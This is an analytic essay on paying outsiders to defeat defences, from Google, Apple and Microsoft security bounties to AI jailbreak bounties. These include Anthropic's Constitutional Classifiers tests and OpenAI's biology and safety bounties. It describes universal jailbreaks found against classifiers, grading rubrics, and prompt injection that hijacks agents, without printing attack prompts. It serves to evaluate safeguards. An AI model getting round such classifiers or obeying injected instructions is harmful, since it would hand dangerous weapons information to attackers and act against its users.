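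In November 2021, Google offered $31,337 for an exploit of a flaw that already had a public patch and up to $50,337 for one that used an unpatched flaw or a new technique (Google, 2021). In February 2022, it raised the maximum to $91,337 and promised at least $20,000 for a new technique used on a duplicate flaw, which had previously earned nothing (Google, 2022). Google also limited the base reward for patched flaws to one per version of the system, or up to 36 a year, which capped the annual cost of those rewards at about $1.1 million.

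That August, Google added a second kernel with experimental mitigations of its own. It expected them to hamper nine of the ten vulnerabilities and ten of the 13 exploits it had received in the previous year. An exploit that also worked on the latest standard kernel earned an extra $21,000, and one that clearly bypassed the new mitigations earned another $21,000. The maximum for a single submission rose to $133,337.

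Vela wrote that mitigations are often hard to quantify and that Google thought the separate payment was a concrete way to do it. By Schechter's reasoning, if a tester who already has an exploit for the standard kernel adapts it to the protected one for $21,000, the mitigations add no more than about $21,000 to the cost of that attack. This limit is rough, because testers who enjoy the work or want the publicity may accept less than an attacker would have to pay.

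By June 2023 Google had paid $1.8 million in total. According to Google (2023), 60 per cent of the past year's submissions, worth around $1 million, had exploited io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that speeds up reading and writing data. All the submissions that bypassed the new mitigations had used it too. Google restricted io_uring in its own products to trusted components, which removed the route those submissions had taken but left it unclear how good the mitigations were. The mitigations may have held up well against flaws elsewhere in the kernel, or testers may have gone where flaws were easiest to find.

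Google then renamed the programme kernelCTF and focused it on the latest kernel and on Google's own mitigations. The published rules define a bypass unusually precisely, requiring the exploit to use a kind of flaw that the mitigation is supposed to stop. Google also updates the protected kernel less often than the others, which gives testers more publicly known flaws to use and more time to concentrate on the defence.

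An exploit must also succeed in at least 70 per cent of runs on the protected kernel, because one of the kernel's protections depends on chance. An automated process runs the exploit repeatedly and reports the success rate. The threshold makes sense for a kernel, where a failed attempt can crash the machine and alert its owner. It would work poorly for AI models, because an unreliable jailbreak can still be useful to an attacker.

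Testers can read the source code of Linux and of Google's mitigations. They must publish their exploits to be paid, and Google waits until 30 days after the vulnerability becomes public before processing a reward. A tester who uses an unpatched flaw first sends Google only the captured flag and a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the exploit file. The tester reports the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team and gives Google the details after the patch is out. Google can then check the file against the hash, so the tester can establish a claim without giving Google a working attack on unpatched computers.

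### Chrome's MiraclePtr and V8 sandbox

Google also offers rewards for defeating two defences in its Chrome browser. One of them, MiraclePtr, protects against bugs in which a program uses memory it has already given up. It tracks references to a piece of memory and prevents its reuse while any protected reference remains. To defeat MiraclePtr, a tester must show that an attacker can still exploit such a bug in code it covers. Google turned it on for most versions of Chrome in 2023, and the code is public.

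Google's largest Chrome reward of 2024 was $100,115, paid to a researcher known as Mickey for bypassing MiraclePtr, according to its review of that year's bounties. In August 2024 Google raised the reward for a MiraclePtr bypass to $250,128. It also stopped treating most of the flaws that MiraclePtr covers as security bugs. This made the defence much more important, because a bypass could make flaws that Google no longer hurried to fix exploitable again. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that the bonus was still up to $250,000, even as Google prepared to pay less for some individual bugs.

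The V8 sandbox confines V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, to its own region of memory. Google assumes that an attacker has already found a flaw in V8 and can change anything inside that region. A bypass is a way to corrupt memory outside the region. Google supplies a test mode that gives researchers the attacker's access, so they don't need to find a V8 flaw first. Google added the sandbox to Chrome's bounty in April 2024, while still warning that it had problems to solve before the sandbox became a strong barrier. The rewards were therefore small, at most about $20,000 for a good report.

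Google runs a separate contest, v8CTF, for attacks on V8 in general. SecurityWeek reported that the contest pays $10,000 for each valid exploit, including exploits of known flaws.

### Lockdown Mode and Private Cloud Compute

In July 2022 Apple announced Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting for people who might be targets of commercial spyware, such as journalists and activists. It blocks most kinds of message attachment, turns off some web features and refuses certain calls from strangers. Apple doubled its rewards for attacks that worked with Lockdown Mode on, to a maximum of $2 million. Since November 2025 a Lockdown Mode bypass has earned one of the bonuses that can raise Apple's top payment above $5 million.

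Apple publishes what Lockdown Mode restricts, but little of the iPhone's source code. It lends selected researchers iPhones set up to run the researchers' own tools. In October 2025 it said it had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020. That total does not show how much, if any, was for Lockdown Mode.

Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in June 2024, consists of servers that answer AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promised that the servers use a person's data only to answer the request and keep nothing afterwards, that its own staff cannot get at the data, and that an attacker cannot single out one user without attacking the whole system. Outsiders can check these claims because an iPhone sends requests only to servers that prove they are running software listed in a public log.

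In October 2024 Apple opened the system to all researchers and attached a reward to each kind of failure:

| What the tester achieves | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Runs code with unrestricted privileges through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Reaches users' requests, or sensitive details about them, through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Reaches users' requests or other sensitive details from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
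| Gets a server to run software that it has not proved to the user's phone | $100,000 |
| Finds data exposed by accident through a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

Researchers can download the software that runs on the servers, run it in a virtual machine on a Mac and read the source code of some of its security components. This lets them do most of the work without touching anyone's real requests. The bounty covers the privacy of the requests, not the content of the AI model's answers.

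### Hydra, or making theft pay less

In *Enter the Hydra* (2018), Lorenz Breidenbach, Philip Daian, Florian Tramèr and Ari Juels proposed making a flaw worth less to a thief instead of raising bounties to compete with what criminals could earn. They designed the scheme for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money without a human operator.

Someone who finds a serious flaw in an ordinary smart contract holding $10 million may be able to take all of it. A bounty would have to approach $10 million to compete with that, and the owners cannot sensibly pay that much to protect $10 million. A Hydra contract runs several versions of the same program, written independently by different programmers, and each version handles every transaction. If one gives a different answer from the others, the contract stops, pays a bounty to whoever caused the disagreement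 and protects the remaining money.

A flaw in one version therefore earns a bounty but cannot be used to steal. Theft requires a flaw that makes every version give the same wrong answer. Let V be the money in the contract and p the finder's chance of obtaining such a flaw before somebody else reports the first one. Waiting is worth about pV, so a finder who cares only about money will report at once if the bounty is larger than pV. In an ordinary contract, p is close to 1. If independent versions reduce p to one in a thousand, any bounty over $10,000 protects $10 million.

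Breidenbach and colleagues also had to stop thieves from copying claims. Transactions on a blockchain such as Ethereum are visible before they take effect, so someone could see a tester's claim and pay to have a copy processed first. To prevent this, the team designed what they called submarine commitments, which hide a claim among ordinary transactions until it is too late to get a copy processed before it. They built two working examples, a digital token and a simple game.

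The approach depends on p, which may often be higher than it would be if versions failed independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities, and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem. The approach also needs a program with one correct answer for each input. Two AI safety classifiers would often disagree about borderline requests, and a disagreement would not show that either had failed.

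### Writing down what a defence promises

A reward for defeating a defence means little until everyone knows what the defence is supposed to do. Critics of Telegram and of Bernstein argued about this after flaws were found. Microsoft and HP, whose researchers were involved, likewise disagreed about which configurations mattered.

In June 2018 Microsoft published draft criteria for deciding which Windows flaws it would repair, and a fuller version followed in September. According to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018), Microsoft asks whether a flaw violates a promise made by a security feature, or by a boundary between parts of the system, that it has committed to defend, and whether the flaw is severe enough to repair. Microsoft (2018) said it wanted researchers to know in advance what to expect.

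In the criteria, Microsoft gives each feature a one-sentence goal. For BitLocker, which encrypts disks, the goal is that nobody can obtain the encrypted data while the device is off, so a tester who reads the disk of a running machine has not defeated it. Microsoft also ties its bounty for test versions of Windows to the criteria, and pays only for flaws in features that it has committed to repairing and has listed as eligible.

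Microsoft classes some mitigations as defence in depth because limits in their design prevent them from guaranteeing protection. Threatpost reported that, in Microsoft's view, a bypass of one of these poses no direct risk, because the attacker still needs another flaw or must trick the user. Microsoft nevertheless pays for some of these bypasses. Without a guarantee to test against, the bounty terms have to define what counts as a bypass. For DEP, a bypass must make it possible to run code from memory that should hold only data, in a program with DEP fully on, which an outsider can check without asking Microsoft what it intended.

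When a reward is tied to a written promise, its going unclaimed is also evidence mainly for that promise. If nobody claims Apple's $100,000 for running unproved server software, that is some evidence that this promise holds, but almost none that the others do.

### Repeatable tests, inspection and price

The best of these tests let researchers attack the defence without first finding a new flaw. Microsoft accepted flaws it had already patched, Google left known flaws in its protected kernel, and the V8 test mode starts researchers in the position an attacker would reach by exploiting a flaw. Testers can then spend nearly all their time on the defence, so a lack of claims is better evidence of the defence's strength and depends less on how hard flaws are to find. An AI developer could do something similar by letting testers attack a safety classifier guarding a model that has not been trained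 to refuse.

Researchers can study the source code of Chrome and Linux, and they can inspect the closed programs in Windows on their own computers. An AI safeguard usually runs on the developer's servers, where outsiders can send requests but cannot see how it decides. They have to work by trial and error, which is closer to a real outsider's position but a poor way to find faults in the design. The developer does get a complete log of the attempts, which Google and Microsoft lacked, and could use it to estimate how much effort the testers made.

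Rising rewards can be a sign that a company expects attacks to become harder. Google raised its MiraclePtr reward after someone had won the earlier amount, and it set the V8 sandbox reward low at first, while the design was unfinished. The increases for the Linux kernel are harder to interpret, because in 2021 and 2022 Google was also trying to attract more researchers, and its payments kept growing. A company can double a reward without improving its defence, so an increase is better evidence of progress if testers tried at the old reward, the company fixed what they found, and the next bypass then took longer to appear.

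## The first bounties for AI behaviour and Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, 2018 to early 2026

By 2018 Microsoft had been paying for ways to bypass its Windows defences for almost five years, but whether to pay outsiders to attack AI systems was still a research question. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) asked, without answering, whether AI companies should offer bounties for flaws specific to AI, whether governments or charities could pay when a company would not, and what would count as a patch for an AI system.

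*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety problems. Outsiders had little incentive and no formal route to report such problems, so complaints often appeared in the press and on social media. Developers would first have to settle how much to pay for problems of different severity, how to judge submissions and when to disclose them. Under the proposal, they could pay for reports of problems that nobody could yet fix, because users would still benefit from accurate documentation. The paper also warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to provide strong assurance.

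### Twitter's bias bounty

In October 2020, Twitter users complained that its photo-cropping tool treated people unequally. The tool chose white faces over Black ones, according to The Next Web (2021). Twitter's own tests confirmed unequal treatment, and in May 2021 the company began showing most photos uncropped. From 30 July to 6 August, it ran what Twitter (2021) called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty, which it kept separate from its security bounty. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter. Twitter published the cropping model and its code so that entrants could experiment on their own computers.

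Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes writing the scoring rules as the hardest part. The rules had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms that nobody at Twitter had thought of. Bogdan Kulynych won the $3,500 first prize for showing that the model preferred slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely picked out people with white hair and that it favoured English over Arabic script. Several entrants reported similar harms, which strengthened the evidence, whereas an ordinary bounty would have rejected the later reports as duplicates. Twitter traced the biases to the core of the model, which had probably learned them from its training data.

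The prizes in Twitter's 2021 bias bounty totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* put this at $1,400 for each of the five winners. It also objected that Twitter had opened up a fairly unimportant algorithm, which people could already test by posting pictures, instead of the one that chose what users saw in their timelines. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes a later workshop on queer perspectives that called for communities to own such programmes.

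Entrants in Twitter's contest had no defence to bypass, so it was not a bypass bounty. But developers faced the same difficulty in scoring harm when they began paying for jailbreaks.

### Why OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks

OpenAI opened a security bounty program through Bugcrowd in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. SC Media reported that the program rewarded 14 vulnerabilities on the first day, at an average of $1,287.50 each. The program did not pay for jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) quoted this exclusion and the start of OpenAI's explanation on launch day.

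OpenAI's rules were much the same in November 2025. The content of prompts and answers was out of scope unless it had a security effect that OpenAI's staff could verify directly on one of the listed services. Persuading a model to write malicious code did not qualify, nor did answers that the model made up. OpenAI said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. It asked people to report them through a separate form and extended its safe harbour to model research that followed its policy. It also said that it might reward academic papers in very limited cases.

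Jailbreaks are hard to fix, as OpenAI said, but that is a weaker reason not to pay for them, because a company can also use a bounty to learn about a design, as Microsoft did. Cost may also have been a reason, although OpenAI did not mention it. If almost anyone could jailbreak the models of 2023, OpenAI would have paid many people under an open offer to confirm what it already knew.

A bounty for jailbreaks makes more sense when the company has a specific defence to test and defines a successful jailbreak so strictly that few people can achieve one. OpenAI later ran private bounties of this kind on biological risks, while keeping jailbreaks out of scope in its public safety bounty.

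### Anthropic's prototype bounty

Anthropic already ran an invitation-only bounty with HackerOne for safety problems in its released models. In August 2024 it announced an extension, with rewards of up to $15,000, for a safeguard it had not yet released. The announcement mentioned universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks as well as for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the test that followed used only questions about CBRN weapons.

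Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the safeguard and the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Two safety classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checked each request, and the other checked the answer as the model generated it and could stop it partway through. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. They had a model generate thousands of example requests and answers from the list, then trained the classifiers on them. They could cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining.

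About 800 people applied to attack the system. Anthropic used another of its models, Claude 3 Opus, to score the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people in all. The researchers counted 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. The testers ranged from professors and full-time bounty hunters to beginners. Anthropic told them how the system was built and gave them ten forbidden questions, chosen so that the list would not be dangerous.

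To win the full reward, a tester needed one technique that got detailed answers to all ten questions. Grading worked as follows:

1. The researchers put each question to a version of the model without safety training and collected its answers.
2. From these answers, an AI model drew up a rubric, a list of the key points that a detailed answer should contain.
3. A second model read the tester's answer and counted how many of those points it included.
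4. The answer passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average.

One rubric had 12 points, and the unguarded model averaged 9.2, so a tester's answer needed five points to pass. For most of the programme, testers learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. Partial success earned some money, and testers earned more for each additional question they passed. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys.

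No technique succeeded on all ten questions. Testers submitted 113 reports, and the researchers analysed 85 after removing invalid, off-topic and superseded ones. Nine reports passed on at least seven questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best tester passed on six questions across all of their reports.

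Sharma and colleagues read many of the high-scoring answers and judged them much less useful than their scores suggested, because they contained points from the rubric but not enough for someone to carry out the process. The grading system had been easier to defeat than the classifiers. This is a reasonable defence of the result, but it also shows that the result depended heavily on the grading. Without expert reading, the nine reports would look like near misses, and an equally mistaken rubric could give a failing score to an answer that a chemist would find useful.

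### How many hours, and what they covered

Anthropic measured testers' effort better than most earlier bounty organisers did. Its researchers divided testers' request logs into short periods and counted a tester as working in any period when they made at least one request. They chose the length of the periods to match the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's summaries is the low end of that range. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that self-reported hours may be too high, which would make the estimate too high as well.

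Active testers spent about 26 hours each on average, and payments averaged about $20 an hour. With partial rewards, the work paid much more than it would have with a single $15,000 prize, but still little for experts. By the 3/T rule, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak rule out only rates above about one find per 1,600 hours, and only for similar testers using similar attacks.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how its engineers had connected the classifier to the model, and did not count it as a defeat of the classifier. That is fair if the question is whether the classifier can recognise forbidden content, but an attacker would not care which part of the system had failed. The null result therefore applies to the classifiers, not to the whole system that testers were using. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham,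 Wei and colleagues, 2026) later reported from experience that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much the partial successes would help an attacker. Their model, which they called illustrative, divides a weapons process into N steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets only partial information. The 60 per cent figure comes from the best tester, who got detailed answers to six of ten questions. The chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6^N, or about 0.6 per cent for ten steps. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and it doesn't account for an attacker finding the missing answers elsewhere.

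### What the prototype cost

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. It was also expensive to run, because both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were guarding. Anthropic had put robustness first and said the system was impractical. A filter that blocked every request would pass any bounty, so failure to find a jailbreak is little evidence for a design unless the refusal rate is reported too.

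The researchers then built classifiers that needed less computing power, using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a constitution about chemical weapons. They gave these classifiers many more examples of harmless content and adjusted the thresholds. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computing use rose by 23.7 per cent. Of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts, 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them.

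Sharma and colleagues concluded from both sets of results that it was feasible to defend against universal jailbreaks and still have a usable product, although the results came from two different systems. People had attacked the prototype for months without finding a universal jailbreak, but it was unusable. The cheaper version was usable, but it had faced only automated attempts, which could not adapt after a refusal. The researchers had made that test harder by keeping some kinds of attempt out of the training data, though they could include only kinds they knew about. Anthropic still had to let people attack a version close to one it could release.

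### The February 2025 demo

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic published the results and invited the public to attack a demo for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the demo's eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. There was no prize at first, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

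Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them, a team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the remaining two passed with several separate jailbreaks. Different participants won the two prizes, and Anthropic decided to pay the other two participants as well, which brought the total to $55,000.

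| | Prototype bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One resubmission after grading | Automatic grading, as often as needed |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | About 3,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

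The participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. The figure of 339 participants may be too low. Anthropic's chart shows the same number passing the first question, so the figure seems to leave out anyone who failed it.

The automatic grader, a version of Claude, made some errors. It refused to mark about 1 per cent of all submissions, and about 10 per cent of those on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that better grading would have changed the result for 0.26 per cent of all submissions. It regraded the work of the two people who had stopped after seven levels, so the count of four winners is probably right.

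### Why the two results do not conflict

The two groups attacked different systems. Anthropic said the demo used its new technique, and the demo probably resembled the paper's lower-compute classifiers, which also covered chemical weapons. Anthropic did not publish the demo's refusal rate. If it was anywhere near that of the lower-compute classifiers, the demo let through many requests that the prototype would have blocked, probably including some jailbreaks.

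The questions also differed. In the prototype bounty, only four reports got past the safeguard on the hardest question, but more than 30 did on the easiest, so replacing a few questions could change the outcome even if the classifiers stayed the same. A technique for the demo had to work on eight questions, all from one field, instead of ten. Demo participants could also check each attempt immediately, while prototype testers usually had a single retry.

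Chance could explain part of the difference. If both systems were equally strong and people found universal jailbreaks at the demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the probability of finding none in 4,720 hours would be e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28 per cent. The four complete passes are less useful for this comparison because two of them combined separate jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic had judged the prototype by what a single technique could do.

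Anthropic concluded that the classifiers could help reduce the risk, especially in combination with other methods, and the demo supports this modest claim. Before the results came in, Anthropic also wrote that jailbreaks take far more effort to discover when classifiers are in use. Neither test measured this directly, because no group of testers attacked the same model without classifiers.

The 3,700 hours include every participant's work, so they don't measure the effort needed to break the system. The winning team needed no more than a week, and an equally skilled attacker would need something closer to that.

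Anthropic argued that the demo was easier than a real attack. A real attacker would have no grader and would have to judge an answer by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic could also monitor traffic and update the classifiers during an attack. Both points are sound for an amateur, but an expert needs the grader less, and a real attacker could take longer than the demo's one week. Participants also knew the eight questions in advance and could adjust a technique until it worked on all of them. The same technique might have worked less well on questions they had not seen.

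### The 2025 programme and the standing offer

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a third test, with rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks about CBRN weapons. It invited testers from the 2024 programme and accepted new applicants. Participants tried to bypass an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The classifiers were meant to help meet AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter protections that Anthropic's policy called for on models capable enough to add to the risk from CBRN weapons.

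The programme closed on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on the classifiers guarding its latest model, Claude Opus 4, without giving a result for the old one. A result may have appeared in January 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues reported 13 serious jailbreaks against "last-generation" classifiers that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four of which worked on every question. They did not name the programme, but the model matches. If the results do come from it, the bounty was good at finding weaknesses, but outsiders waited about eight months to learn of them, whereas Anthropic had published its defeat in the February demo within three days.

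Anthropic now offers a standing bounty of up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March. The program covers only biological threats, so an absence of claims is not evidence that the safeguards against chemical weapons work. Accepted testers receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to the newest model with its live classifiers. Besides finding jailbreaks, Anthropic wants to assess the safeguards continuously, test whether its monitoring detects the attacks, and have a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks already circulating in public.

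Anthropic judges the answers on a sliding scale, by its own criteria and at its sole discretion. Testers must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which lets them say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, the names of other testers or any jailbreak without permission, even if Anthropic has already dealt with the jailbreak. Anthropic may keep, use and publish whatever they submit.

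Secrecy about working jailbreaks and the questions is easy to justify, but the same agreement also covers "any other information related to the Program", which presumably includes how many people have tried and what Anthropic has paid them. Outsiders therefore cannot learn from testers whether anyone has claimed the reward or, if no one has, how hard people have tried. Only Anthropic can publish the figures. As with the improved Bramah lock, the record starts over whenever Anthropic releases a new model or new classifiers.

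### Testing the next generation

Cunningham and colleagues also reported the most detailed comparison so far of one company's classifiers under attack, based on bounties run on four designs in turn. The first was the last-generation system, with separate classifiers for requests and answers. The second used one "exchange classifier", which read the request and the answer together. The third used a small classifier that needed little compute to flag exchanges for a larger one to check. The fourth began with a probe, a very simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes. It sent suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, to a separate classifier and combined the two scores.

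Testers again tried to get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons, and an answer again counted as a success only if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The researchers called a jailbreak high-risk if it succeeded on more than five questions.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
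| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four complete jailbreaks of the last-generation system. The complete jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The final system is much more practical than the 2024 prototype. Anthropic ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1 per cent to the computing required. The robustness and usability figures now describe the same design, unlike in February 2025.

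The evidence that it is also stronger is less firm. Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by the number of high-risk jailbreaks per thousand queries, which fell from 0.019 for the last-generation system to 0.005 for the final one. But the second figure is based on a single jailbreak. At the old rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. They would have found an average of 1.1 jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, with about a 32 per cent chance of finding none. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the last-generation system. That is better evidence of progress, though it does not show which design is best.

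The rules also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and replaced four of the eight questions. It also showed testers the old questions with their rubrics. Higher pay and more information should make a failure to find jailbreaks more convincing, but smaller partial rewards may have discouraged people from reporting jailbreaks that worked on six questions. A rate per query also depends on how testers work, since someone who sends thousands of automated requests lowers the rate even though the system is no safer.

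Cunningham and colleagues noted that the single high-risk find took 30 hours, longer than the first such find on any other system. Even if all four systems were equally strong, the quickest of 13 finds would usually come sooner than a single find. Total effort on the final system was about 1,736 hours, well under half the estimate for the 2024 prototype.

Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak of the final system depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues had required success on the vast majority of questions in a field, but Cunningham and colleagues, citing them, wrote "a majority". The one high-risk jailbreak of the final system worked on at least six of eight questions, so it would seem to be universal by the looser wording. Cunningham and colleagues were more careful in their results, where they wrote that no jailbreak had answered all eight questions at half the detail of an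 unguarded model. Anthropic wrote simply in its summary that no tester had yet discovered a universal jailbreak. It also wrote that one had been found against the first generation, probably meaning the February demo, and left out the four in the paper's comparison.

The two-stage system offers a rare check on how much an unclaimed reward shows about a system's security. Bounty testers sent it 569,000 queries, almost three times as many as they sent the final system, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues reported that expert testers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

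## OpenAI's bounties and the terms testers accept, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic published the number of testers, their hours and their payments for its first two tests, but took longer to publish later results. OpenAI began offering similar rewards in July 2025. It has announced the terms of each offer but said much less about how testers did. Its biology testers sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers everything they find. Critics object that outsiders cannot check how the company handles claims, or how strongly an unclaimed reward suggests that its safeguards work.

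### The biology bounties

OpenAI's first round covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI (2026) later listed the round among its private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, in this case biological risk.

A round on GPT-5 followed, with applications from 25 August 2025 and testing from 16 September. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first tester to find a single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work in a new chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would earn $10,000. GPT-5 had already been released, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty*, so a winning prompt would have exposed a weakness in a product that people were using.

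OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened to applicants on 23 April 2026. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding assistant. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) announced that this round would become a standing private programme with a reward of $50,000, $15,000 more than Anthropic's standing offer. OpenAI accepts applications at any time and tells participants when the scope changes.

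| | GPT-5 round | GPT-5.5 round | Standing programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from | 25 August 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| System | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, until 27 July | GPT-5.6, then later models |
| Questions | Ten, on biology and chemistry | Five, on biology | A fixed biosafety challenge |
| One jailbreak for every question | $25,000 to the first | $25,000 to the first, raised to $50,000 on 9 July | $50,000 |
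| Several jailbreaks that together answer every question | $10,000 to the first team | No fixed prize | No fixed prize |

OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial success in all three. A tester who needed two prompts to answer everything could have won $10,000 in 2025, but in 2026 would get whatever OpenAI chose to pay. A real attacker has no reason to care whether it takes one prompt or several, so a null result under the 2026 terms covers less of what an attacker might do.

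On the other hand, five questions are easier to clear than ten equally hard ones. A technique with an 80 per cent chance of getting an answer to each question, independently of the others, would clear all ten about 11 per cent of the time and all five about 33 per cent of the time. OpenAI may have chosen harder questions for the later round, so these figures show only the effect of having fewer questions.

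When OpenAI announced the standing programme, it did not say how many people had taken part in any earlier round, how long they had worked or whether anyone had won, and it did not refer readers to a report with those results. The GPT-5.5 prize was probably still unclaimed on 9 July, because it was for the first universal jailbreak and OpenAI would have had little reason to double it for the last 18 days of testing if somebody had already won. But the new announcement doesn't mention a first winner, so OpenAI may instead have decided to pay for every universal jailbreak.

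The prize money alone would not have paid for enough testing to show that the safeguards were strong, even if nobody won in any round. People who value their time at $50 an hour would between them put in at most 500 hours for a $25,000 prize and 1,000 hours for $50,000, assuming they are sure that somebody will win. After 1,000 hours without a find, attackers who spend the same time could still have up to a 95 per cent chance of success. OpenAI may have attracted far more work than that, because beating a famous company's safeguards helps a researcher's reputation. The confidentiality agreement reduces that benefit, since testers cannot show anyone what they did.

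### The public Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public, alongside its older security bounty. It pays for reports of AI-specific harms that may not count as security vulnerabilities. Staff from both programmes sort the reports and can move them between the two.

Most of the listed risks concern agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI pays for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. It also pays for reports of its agents doing something forbidden on OpenAI's website at scale, or doing other things that could plausibly cause material harm. These rules extend to agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes MCP as an open-source standard, introduced by Anthropic in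 2024, that lets AI assistants interact with other computer systems. Testers who examine MCP connections must follow the terms of the other companies involved, presumably because OpenAI cannot grant permission for systems it doesn't own.

Apart from its bounties on agents, OpenAI pays testers who get a model to reveal proprietary information about its reasoning, or who expose other OpenAI secrets. It also pays for ways to get around the controls that block automated accounts and enforce bans.

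General jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are ones that make a model use rude language or give information anyone could find with a search engine. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critic's June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a broader reason from the programme's rules, that disallowed content is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

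OpenAI pays for reports of prompt injection even though it probably has no complete fix either, so the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks cannot fully explain why the two are treated differently. Two other differences matter more. A prompt injection harms a user who has done nothing wrong, and the damage is easy to demonstrate, whereas someone has to judge whether a jailbroken answer is dangerous. OpenAI can also limit what a hijacked agent can do, so a report about one often suggests a practical repair.

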